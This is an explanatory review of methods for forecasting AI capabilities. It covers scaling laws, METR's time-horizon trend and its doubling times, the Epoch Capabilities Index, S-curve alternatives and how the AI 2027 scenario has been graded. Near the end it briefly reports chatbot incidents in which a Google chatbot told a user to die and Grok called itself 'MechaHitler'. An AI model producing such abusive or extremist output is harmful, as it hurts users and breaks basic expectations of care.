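The number of errors falls steadily, but the score in the last column barely moves and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates the effect, because a model with 50% or 60% accuracy per step would probably score exactly zero on only 100 problems.

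Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models doing two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The jump became a smooth rise when they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, and adding more test problems showed that even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, they found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. That figure would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those two rules.

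The reply's scoring explanation works well for arithmetic. However, Wei and colleagues had already considered it and called it incomplete, because jumps also occur on tasks where the model only has to choose a category, with no chain of steps to get right. It also does not explain why accuracy on the individual steps rises when it does.

Smoother scoring doesn't always remove the jump. Du, Zeng and colleagues (*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, 2024) scored MMLU by the probability of the right answer and by the Brier score. Under both, models started to improve only after their loss fell below a certain level. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, since researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures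 during single training runs. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves wrote that language models might still have emergent abilities and that their criticism concerned the cases claimed so far.

Even where the reply is right, it gives forecasters only part of what they need. A user who needs all ten steps to be correct cares about the last column of the table. Forecasters can predict per-step accuracy and convert it to a ten-step score, but the conversion magnifies errors. If they predict 90% accuracy per step and the true figure is between 88% and 92%, the ten-step score could be anywhere from 28% to 43%.

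### Methods for predicting task scores

The most direct method is to fit an S-curve to scores and training compute. In the usual version, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a constant. If that constant is 3, a score of 10% rises to 25%, then 50%, 75% and 90%. Owen (2024) fitted such curves to public models from many developers. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) points out that pooling models this way has a weakness, because some developers get much more capability than others from the same compute.

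Ruan and colleagues therefore replaced compute with a measure of capability. Across 77 models from 21 families, they found that three composite scores captured about 97% of the differences in the models' results on eight standard benchmarks. The first, a kind of general ability, captured nearly 80%. They then fitted S-curves to predict results on harder tasks from the composites. In most tests, they fitted the curves to the 47 models with no more training compute than Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, and predicted the results of the 30 stronger ones.

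On four tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent, Ruan and colleagues' formulas, which use a model's standard benchmark scores as an input, gave much more accurate forecasts than compute did. The method also predicted GPT-4's score on two tests of AI agents from the results of weaker models. Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions remained accurate. A forecaster can use the formulas to predict how a model with certain benchmark scores will do on a new task, but not when such a model will exist.

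*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to predict when models will start to succeed at tasks that every existing model fails. A model that fails a task when given a few examples may succeed after fine-tuning (extra training on the task), and with more fine-tuning, weaker models can succeed. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on varying amounts of data, then extrapolated the trend to almost no data to estimate the loss at which models would start to succeed without fine-tuning.

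Snell and colleagues checked their estimates against larger models on four benchmarks. All four were within 0.1 of the true loss, which was their standard for success. The method could predict up to 4.3 times ahead in training compute on MMLU and 3.9 times on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but only about twice ahead on the other two. An error of 0.1 can also be large in practice. In a separate forecast for a hard programming test, they estimated that success would begin at a loss 0.15 below that of a 70-billion-parameter model, which they translated to a model with about 325 billion parameters.

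Results from 2025 and 2026 are more encouraging, at least under controlled conditions. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* reports that a two-parameter formula describes accuracy well in models of up to 17 billion parameters if the ratio of training tokens to parameters stays fixed. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces fixed formulas with a neural network trained to continue a model's accuracy curve. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for S-curves.

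The newest method raises small models' scores by giving them hints instead of more training. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, gave models part of a worked solution, either its opening or the whole text with some words hidden. In a third version, a stronger model influenced the choice of each token. Small models that score almost nothing on the original test solve some problems with hints, and their scores rise smoothly as the hints increase. The researchers fitted one S-curve in which a given amount of help has the same effect as a fixed amount of compute, then set the help to zero to forecast scores on the original test.

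On GSM8K, the largest Delphi model scored 25.9%. A forecast using the third kind of hint and only models with at most a thousandth of its compute came within 3 points of this score, while an ordinary S-curve was 13 points too low. Across the model families and benchmarks in the main comparison, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The ordinary method can fail badly when it has little data. From two small Qwen2.5 models, it predicted a score near 100% for a larger one that scored 12%, while the forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

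These were forecasts of results that already existed. The main comparison included only cases where some models in a family scored zero and others did not. The accuracy also depended on repeated training runs. With a single run at most sizes, the average error on the Delphi models was 10.2 points instead of 3.3. The method also requires a correct worked solution to every problem, so it can't be used for open research questions.

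### Reinforcement learning and compute at the time of use

All these methods were developed mainly for pre-training. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model attempts tasks and the developer's software strengthens behaviour that earns a good grade. In 2023 this stage made little difference to test results. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did about equally well on multiple-choice exams before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. But today's reasoning models get much of their ability from this stage, so two models with the same pre-training compute can have very different scores.

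*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that in reinforcement learning, the share of problems a model solves follows an S-curve as compute increases, and that this curve fits more reliably than the power law used for pre-training. Predicting where the curve will level off is difficult. Suppose a model scores 40%, 50% and 60% after 500, 1,000 and 2,000 training steps. A straight line that adds 10 points per doubling fits these scores perfectly, but so does an S-curve that starts at 20% and levels off at 80%. At 16,000 steps, the line gives 90% and the S-curve gives 76%.

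In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), both kinds of curve also fitted the early results of several real training runs well, but neither was consistently better at predicting the later results. A curve's good fit to the early part of a run is therefore weak evidence that it will predict the final score accurately.

Scores also rise when a model gets more compute at the time of use, either to reason for longer or to make more attempts. Researchers measure the effect of repeated attempts with pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* tries. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the usual formula as −log(pass@*k*) ≈ *u*·*k*^(−*v*), where *u* and *v* are constants fitted to each model and benchmark.

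On a single problem, repeated attempts raise the chance of success faster than this formula implies. A model with a 10% chance per attempt has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries and is almost certain to succeed in a hundred. Benchmark scores rise more slowly because benchmarks contain some very hard problems. If half the problems have a 10% chance per attempt and half have 0.1%, the model solves 5% of them with one try, 33% with ten and 55% with a hundred. These gains are useful only if something can identify the correct attempt, as Lean does for mathematical proofs. A forecast that gives only the training compute omits the number of attempts, which can change the score tenfold.

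### What outsiders can do

OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size or training compute, and outsiders now lack these figures for many leading models. When a developer does publish the number of parameters and training tokens, anyone can estimate the compute with a rule of thumb. Otherwise, forecasters can work from a model's benchmark scores, as Ruan and colleagues did for GPT-4 and Claude 2, for which they had no compute figures.

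The capability scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also works for models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. It gives each model a capability number, like a chess rating, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope (how quickly scores rise as models improve). Outsiders can also use hints, since the two simpler kinds only require changing the prompt. But outsiders need a family of models built in similar ways, and companies often change their methods between releases.

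A capability scale can replace compute as a measure of how good a model is, but an outsider has to guess how capable the next model will be, whereas a company planning a training run knows how much compute it will use. Most outside forecasters guess by extending the trend in capability against release date.

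## Extending trends over time

The best-known trend in AI capability is METR's time horizon, which rates AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long human experts take to do them. Many forecasters extend this trend because they can do so without knowing how a company trained its models. The main dispute is over how far it can be extended.

### From timed tasks to a trend line

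METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The tasks mostly concern software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to complete the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. The AI agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

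METR next fits a logistic curve for each AI model:

p = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *p* is the model's chance of completing a task that a human finishes in time *t*, and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is 50%. The constant β sets how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer.

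In the 2025 paper, 80% horizons were roughly one-fifth as long as 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86 with natural logarithms. With that β, a model with a five-hour 50% horizon has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task, a 36% chance for a ten-hour task and a 20% chance for a 25-hour task.

The five hours refer to how long the work takes a human, and agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster. The model also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every five-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

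Finally, METR plots log *h* for the leading models against their release dates and fits a straight line. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, with a doubling time of ln 2 divided by the slope. For example, a slope of 1.19 per year gives a doubling time of seven months.

### The doubling time gets shorter

The 2025 paper estimated a doubling time of about seven months for models released from 2019 to 2025. When METR announced the result that March, it was fairly confident only that the true doubling time was between three and twelve months.

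Estimates moved towards the fast end of that range. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days for that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. In January 2026, METR added longer tasks to its suite and removed flawed ones. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, or about 4.3 months. Its estimate of the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, then the leading model, rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes.

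Both of METR's January figures cover the same period, so the new tasks and testing set-up, rather than new progress in AI, shortened the estimated doubling time by a fifth. The drop from seven months to 4.3 months also reflects a later starting date.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November 2026, gave a figure of 3.6 months. METR had again added tasks that take humans far longer, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026), so the choice of tasks may explain part of this change too.

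Small differences in doubling time quickly become large differences in the forecast. Starting from a five-hour horizon:

| Doubling time | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 16 hours | 54 hours |
| 4 months | 40 hours | 320 hours |
| 3.6 months | 50 hours | 508 hours |

Errors in the starting level matter less. If every horizon were ten times too long, reaching any given milestone would take 3.3 more doublings, which would add 23 months at the old rate and 12 months at the newest one.

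### Cotra's forecast for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year. Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by then. Cotra set the median above the trend because growth might have sped up recently, and put the 20th and 80th percentiles at about 15 and 40 hours.

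About five weeks later, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the model's horizon as about 12 hours. One more doubling would reach the forecast, and even on the old seven-month trend that would happen by September. Cotra wrote in March that it was no longer very plausible that agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks by December, and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours.

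Cotra's mistake was to stay close to the long-run trend. Cotra's median forecast implied that the time horizon would double every five to six months. Doubling every four months would have produced a time horizon of 40 hours, which was Cotra's 80th percentile. Two weeks after the forecast, METR published an estimated doubling time of 4.3 months. The expert panel's time-horizon forecasts became outdated just as fast.

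Cotra also doubted that horizons of several weeks would mean much. Debugging one failing test is hard to split between several people, but a month-long project divides fairly well into parts. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, a group of them might manage much longer projects, with some agents assigning work to others. Measured horizons would then grow faster than exponentially. Cotra thought this probably wouldn't fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

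### Wide intervals and few long tasks

Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally, because its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range covers 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at METR's newest rate.

The interval was so wide because METR had few tasks that were too long for the model to solve. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks used for its original estimates took people eight hours or less. The revised suite had 19 software tasks longer than that, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR calculates the interval by repeatedly drawing a random selection of its tasks and fitting the curve again. With so few hard tasks, the result depends heavily on which ones are drawn. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were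 unreliable.

In an essay for METR, one of the 2025 paper's main authors acknowledged that individual horizons were imprecise, and had "no idea" whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The author still defended the slope of the trend, because the lengths of METR's tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000. An error that makes every task look twice as long moves the trend line up without making it steeper.

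*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested the trend by treating the human completion times as uncertain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

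That defence is weaker if the error grows with task length. Suppose METR's estimates are correct at one hour but double the true value at 12 hours. Growth from one hour to 12 would look like 3.6 doublings when it was really 2.6, so an apparent doubling time of four months would really be about 5.5 months. Over the full 10,000-fold range, the same error would change the doubling time by only about 8%. The long-run trend is therefore much more certain than the recent acceleration.

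There is some reason to worry about such an error, because many of the longest tasks have no measured human time. A statistician who works with METR, commenting on *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, recalled that people had completed only about five of the 30 longest. METR estimated the times for the rest. On some tasks with both an estimated and a measured time, the two were within a factor of three of each other only about 60% of the time. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR introduced another bias by assigning stronger professionals to the harder tasks.

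Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, raises a different problem with using human time to measure difficulty. In data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models, tasks that took people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that took two minutes. Above and below that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Extending a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This could have exaggerated progress while horizons were between two and 30 minutes, but it can't explain the growth from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes to the much longer horizons of 2026.

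The 80% horizons are less certain than the 50% ones. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long, because some tasks are much harder than others of the same length and lower the success rate on a randomly chosen task. METR researchers replied that their curve already allows for this, since they fit it to all the tasks of each length. The critic then withdrew the claim that METR's figures described only tasks of typical difficulty. The statistician who works with METR had also modelled the differences in difficulty, and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The two results probably differ because the critic's calculation treated errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty.

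### Why percentages need a logit scale

Time horizons have no upper limit, but most benchmark scores can't go above 100%, so a rising straight line fitted to them eventually predicts impossible scores. Forecasters usually avoid this by converting each score *s* to its logit, ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)), which is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. Logits have no upper or lower limit, and a straight line in logits becomes an S-curve in percentages.

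| Rise in score | Percentage points | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 12% | 2 | 0.20 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 0.81 |
| 96% to 98% | 2 | 0.71 |

On a logit scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is more than three times as large as one from 10% to 12%. If a score has gone from 2% to 4% in six months, extending a straight line in percentage points gives 12% two years later, while extending a straight line in logits gives 42%.

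The logit forecast depends on the accuracy of the two scores used to make it. On a test with 100 questions, a rise from 2% to 4% means two more correct answers, which could easily be luck. The standard error of the difference is about 0.87 logits, more than the difference itself. The scale also needs adjusting for multiple-choice tests, where guessing might give 25%, and for tests with faulty questions that keep even a perfect model below 100%.

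METR's formula has this form. The logit of *p* is β(log *h* − log *t*), so with a β of 0.86, each doubling of the horizon adds about 0.6 to the logit of a model's chance of success on any given task. A model with a 20% chance on a 25-hour task would reach 31% after one doubling, 45% after two and 60% after three. The same progress can therefore appear as steady exponential growth in time horizons and as an S-shaped rise in scores on a fixed test.

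### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* provides a second trend. It uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which can be written as:

score = σ(*a*(*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is the benchmark's slope. METR gets difficulty from human working time, whereas Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together from the scores, which only requires that the benchmarks have enough models in common. For example, if model Y beats model X by one logit on an easy benchmark, and model Z beats model Y by one logit on a hard benchmark with the same slope, then Z is two logits ahead of X, even if X and Z were never tested on the same benchmark.

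Epoch AI's index can continue after individual benchmarks saturate, but its units have no natural meaning. Because Epoch AI estimates all the scores together, adding a new benchmark can change the scores of old models.

The index began to rise roughly twice as fast in early 2024, which suggests that the acceleration in METR's data was not just a result of the tasks METR used. The two trends aren't fully independent, since both come from testing the same companies' models on tasks with checkable answers.

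Cotra's forecast that the record would rise from 154 to 169 by the end of 2026 was also too low. GPT-6 Astra reached 169, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 on 9 November. The record had risen 20 points in ten months, or about 24 a year, compared with the trend of 15.5 a year that Cotra had extended. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra top the index, although neither met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on Epoch's own work tasks.

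Some of that extra speed may come from Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an assessment in which METR found that the company's progress on the index since October 2025 had been about twice as fast as in the preceding 19 months. The interval for that ratio was wide, from 1.3 to 3.

The index also allows a rough estimate of time horizons too long for METR's older tasks to measure. At 15.5 points a year and a doubling every 131 days, each doubling corresponds to about 5.6 points. The 20-point rise in 2026 would then be about 3.6 doublings, which would raise the time horizon from Opus 4.5's 5 hours 20 minutes to about 65 hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites another conversion that gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September. If 50% horizons are still five times as long as 80% horizons, the 50%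 horizon would be about 130 hours. The two estimates differ by a factor of two, but both are far above Cotra's original 24 hours.

Naam cited the conversion to criticize it. OpenAI estimated an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes for its own internal work, and the conversion's result was 133 times as long. The conversion extends a trend on benchmark tasks, so a forecast about ordinary work would need separate evidence.

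### The case for an S-curve

An S-curve that levels off at some maximum time horizon looks almost exactly like an exponential at first. At 10% of its ceiling, it is only 10% below the exponential it started as, and at 25% it is 25% below. METR's errors have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, so the bend would be hard to see before the curve was about halfway up. METR also says it doesn't use S-curves because, with data from only the early part of the curve, tiny changes in the measurements can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

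*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curves to the revised data, including GPT-5.2: steady exponential growth, two kinds of accelerating growth, and an S-curve in ability. All four fitted about equally well, so the past data do little to constrain the forecast. Horizons reach one month in September 2028 with steady growth and in November 2027 with the faster of the two accelerating curves, but almost never reach it with the S-curve.

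Ge and colleagues argued in February 2026 that levelling off was at least as plausible as continued exponential growth. METR had said that S-curves fitted to its data placed the turning point, where growth begins to slow, far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted

*h* = γ · σ(δ₁*d* + δ₂)

to METR's original data, where *d* is the release date and γ is the ceiling. This is the fit that put the turning point in June 2025, already in the past when they wrote. Measured in hours, progress since late 2024 had looked more like a straight line than an exponential.

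The result depends on measuring errors in hours instead of log hours. GPT-2's horizon was around one or two seconds. A curve that puts it at two minutes is wrong by a factor of about 100, but this adds only about 4 square minutes to the total squared error. Missing GPT-5's 137 minutes by 20% adds about 750. The newest models therefore almost entirely determine a fit in hours, and most of the six-year trend has little effect on it. In log hours, an error of a factor of two counts equally for every model.

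The two approaches also estimate different things. A fit in hours estimates the date when the monthly gain in horizon length stops increasing. By then, percentage growth has already fallen to half its initial rate, so an S-curve with a turning point in June 2025 implies that the doubling time was by then twice as long as at the start, whereas METR's estimates of the doubling time got shorter.

Ge and colleagues reported a mean squared error of 27 for their S-curve and 340 for METR's line, or typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. This comparison favours the S-curve because METR chose its line to minimise errors in log hours. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, and that it didn't test any of the fits on models left out of the fitting data.

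### Two components

Their second argument offers a reason to expect a slowdown. New technologies often improve quickly when first introduced and then level off. Ge and colleagues suggest that base models went through this stage first, and that reasoning took over when OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. Their formula for a reasoning model is

*h* = γ₁ · *b*(*d*) · (1 + γ₂ · *r*(*d*))

where *b* is the quality of the base model and *r* the quality of its reasoning. The two multiply because better reasoning is worth more on top of a stronger base model. If each follows an S-curve, rapid progress in reasoning can hide a slowdown in base models, and the total looks exponential until reasoning slows too.

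Ge and colleagues also tried exponential curves for *b* and *r*. These had a mean squared error of 2,875, compared with 204 for the S-curves, which they took as a sign that S-shaped growth was more plausible. But if γ₂ is close to zero, the exponential version becomes an ordinary exponential like METR's, which had an error of 340. The error of 2,875 must therefore come partly from how they fitted the curves. They chose the parameters to match success rates on individual tasks and only afterwards measured the error in time horizons.

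They also proved that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as each component passes its turning point, and finally levels off. Percentage growth in this simplified version can only slow down, so the model can't produce an acceleration like the one in METR's data. The fitted version can, because its reasoning curve may be steeper than its base curve.

Ge and colleagues considered continued exponential growth plausible too, and asked others to check which curves had predicted better once more data arrived.

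### The S-curves against later models

The simple S-curve failed first. It reaches half its ceiling in June 2025 and passes close to the recent models, so that halfway value can't have been much above GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes that August. The ceiling is therefore no more than about 4.6 hours. In December 2025, after the last model in Ge and colleagues' data, METR had already measured Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, but this was weak evidence because the interval extended down to 1 hour 49 minutes. METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart 11 days after the date on Ge and colleagues' paper, with a central estimate of 12 hours. The lower bound of 5.3 hours is also above the ceiling, but it is not decisive because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

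The two-component version lasted longer because it stayed close to METR's line until about July 2026. On the seven-month trend, GPT-5's horizon would have grown to nearly seven hours by then. The version projected that reasoning would be halfway up its curve in June 2026 and base models well past their turning point, so horizons could at most roughly double again, to about 14 hours. Conversions from the Epoch index give 65 and 130 hours, both well above that limit. These conversions are indirect, and an error of a factor of five or more can't be ruled out, but METR's November update also found the exponential trend continuing on its new, longer tasks.

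OpenAI has published the loss of 13 of its base models on a fixed set of its own code. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's finding that this loss has fallen about four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. If base models had been levelling off since November 2024, the loss should have fallen more slowly. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. These results weaken the support that the two-component fit gave to Sutskever's prediction about pre-training.

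The Epoch index and METR's capability index show no matching break at the start of 2026. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long reasoning, and that this can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss hardly changes. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, similarly writes that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capabilities with almost no change in loss. If METR's hypothesis is correct, forecasters can't assume that a change of pace in one measure means an equal change in another.

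Ge and colleagues' broader claim, that exponential growth will end unless new breakthroughs sustain it, is harder to test because they didn't say what would count as a breakthrough. The old exponential forecast also did badly. Extended from GPT-5 to November 2026 with a seven-month doubling time, it gives a horizon of about ten hours, which is more than twice the S-curve's ceiling but far below either conversion from the Epoch index.

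## Detailed scenarios and public bets

Some forecasters write a dated story about how AI models, companies and governments will develop together. The best-known example is AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo's research group, the AI Futures Project, released in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds AI agents that speed up its research. During 2027 the agents take over coding, then research, and become superintelligent. Other forecasters turn a broad disagreement into a bet on one event, with written terms and a deadline.

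### What a story adds, and what it costs

In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) described the method he later used for AI 2027. He wrote a history of the coming year, assumed it had happened, wrote the next year's history on that basis, and so on.

A detailed scenario commits its author to intermediate steps, such as benchmark scores and company revenues, that readers can check as they come due. If a step comes late, readers can identify it and ask whether later steps depend on it. A forecast that says only that AI has a 50% chance of replacing programmers by 2028 gives readers almost nothing to check before then.

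Writing a story can also change the writer's mind. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), Kokotajlo says that a story, unlike a narrow forecast, makes the writer work through each step. Some possibilities seem crazy until the writer does this and finds that every step makes sense, he says, while others seem plausible until the writer can't fix the holes in the plot.

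Kokotajlo also said that a full story is much less likely to come true than a few specific claims. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the ones before it, the chance that the whole story comes true is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

The dates in a scenario also tend to be too early. Suppose six steps must happen one after another, and each has a 60% chance of taking three months and a 40% chance of taking eight. A writer who always picks the likelier duration gets a total of 18 months, but the average is 30 months, and the chance of finishing in 18 months is under 5%. In AI 2027, AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027, but co-author Eli Lifland's median for this was 2030, according to a later update by the AI Futures Project.

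### How the authors graded 2025

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the pace of real events with the pace in their scenario. Their pace-of-progress multiplier is 1 if events are on schedule and 0.5 if they are moving half as fast as the scenario predicted.

OpenAI's valuation, for example, was $300 billion when AI 2027 came out. In the scenario, valuations reach $500 billion about two months later, in June 2025. OpenAI's took about six months, until October, so the multiplier is roughly 2/6, or 0.33. Lifland put it at 0.44 in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts. Counting days instead of whole months could explain the difference.

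The scenario's other predictions varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted pace.

Lifland and Kokotajlo put overall quantitative progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, then applied that pace to the rest of the scenario. When they published AI 2027, the start of 2027 was 21 months away. At 65% of the pace, that becomes 32 months, which moves the start of 2027 to December 2027. The end of 2027 similarly moves to mid-2029. After also allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they placed the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

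The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. A footnote to *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* explains that seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Averaging within each category first, then across categories, gave 58% to 66%. Taking all 15 predictions together gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

To see why, suppose that the seven computing predictions are exactly on pace, the other eight are at half pace, and computing is one of five categories. The average over predictions is (7 × 1 + 8 × 0.5) / 15, or 73%. The average over categories is (1 + 4 × 0.5) / 5, or 60%. Averaging over categories made the scenario look less accurate, but the authors reasonably preferred it because they were less sure what a given amount of computing would achieve than how much computing there would be.

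The grade for time horizons depends on which curve is used for comparison, because the curve originally published contained an error. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace in a typical model run in which superhuman coding arrives in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the originally published curve.

The lowest grade, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. Second Thoughts argued that this was the most important part of the forecast, because the dramatic events of 2027 depend on it. Kokotajlo replied that the grade was low mainly because he and his co-authors now thought they had overestimated the speed-up at the start of the story. As an invented example, suppose they had thought AI made research 10% faster in April 2025 and predicted 40% by the end of the year, but the true figures were 0% and 15%. The speed-up would have grown by 15 points, half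 the predicted 30. Measured from the mistaken starting point of 10%, it would have grown by only 5 points, or 17% of the prediction.

Lifland and Kokotajlo were more lenient with passages that contained no numbers, judging most of them to be on pace. In the story, coding agents take instructions through the workplace chat programs Slack and Teams. They found no especially large use of agents there but thought the prediction was correct in spirit. They had also predicted no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as a Google chatbot telling a user to die. In 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". They listed this as a potential counterexample but left the verdict open because users had partly prompted the behavior.

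In July 2026 they added a note that the pace was closer to 75%. The AI Futures Project's fuller update in August gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on the metrics and the averaging method. That update left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the large miss on SWE-bench, and the computing predictions for late 2025. The rise from 65% to 75% therefore reflects a different set of questions as well as faster progress.

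The update also reported clear misses. A survey measure of public attention to AI had not risen at all. In the story, China's government brings the country's AI projects together by mid-2026, but the update reported no sign of this.

### From behind schedule to ahead of it

In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making AI progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. They said this was ahead of the scenario, which reaches that level five months later.

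METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled and guessed that AI caused "perhaps ≈80%" of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, so AI's contribution would be a factor of about 1.7. METR's range for the overall acceleration, 1.3 to 3 times, gives a range of about 1.2 to 2.4 for AI's contribution. At the low end, the five-month lead would shrink or disappear.

The claim concerns one company and one measure, which is close to the measure that received the lowest grade in February. A change from far behind to five months ahead in nine months is surprisingly large. Some of the change is probably real, since Anthropic's models improved quickly in 2026, but the February figure was an educated guess and METR's estimate used a different method.

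The group's own model had made such a result look unlikely. In August, even the most aggressive version, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration of at least 1.7 times by November. Lifland and colleagues could not establish what was wrong with the model, but they still changed their forecasts substantially. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that before 2029 an AI company would do better with only AI researchers than with only the best human researchers. By November, all the authors thought this would probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down.

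### Outside graders

Authors who grade their own scenario have an interest in the result, so independent grades are useful. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), run by someone with no connection to the authors, follows 53 predictions. In April 2026 it listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable.

The tracker lists 51% of predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track, but only 26% had been confirmed. A grade of "on track" is itself a forecast. The grader also calibrates some grades against those of the AI Futures Project, so the two sets aren't fully independent.

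Most of the predicted capabilities arrived later than the story had them, but several predicted developments in security and government came early. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, an ability that had emerged as a side effect of better coding and reasoning. The tracker matches this to a model from early 2027 in the story. If dangerous abilities can arrive before the general capabilities that are supposed to produce them, a single multiplier for the whole story can be misleading.

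FutureSearch's forecasters contributed to the original AI 2027 timelines but expected slower progress. The author of their *AI 2027 Update* (2026) had found the scenario farfetched, but a year later was struck by its parallels with actual events and moved the forecast for superhuman coding from 2032 to 2031. The author also admitted having no way to measure how many of a story's details were right.

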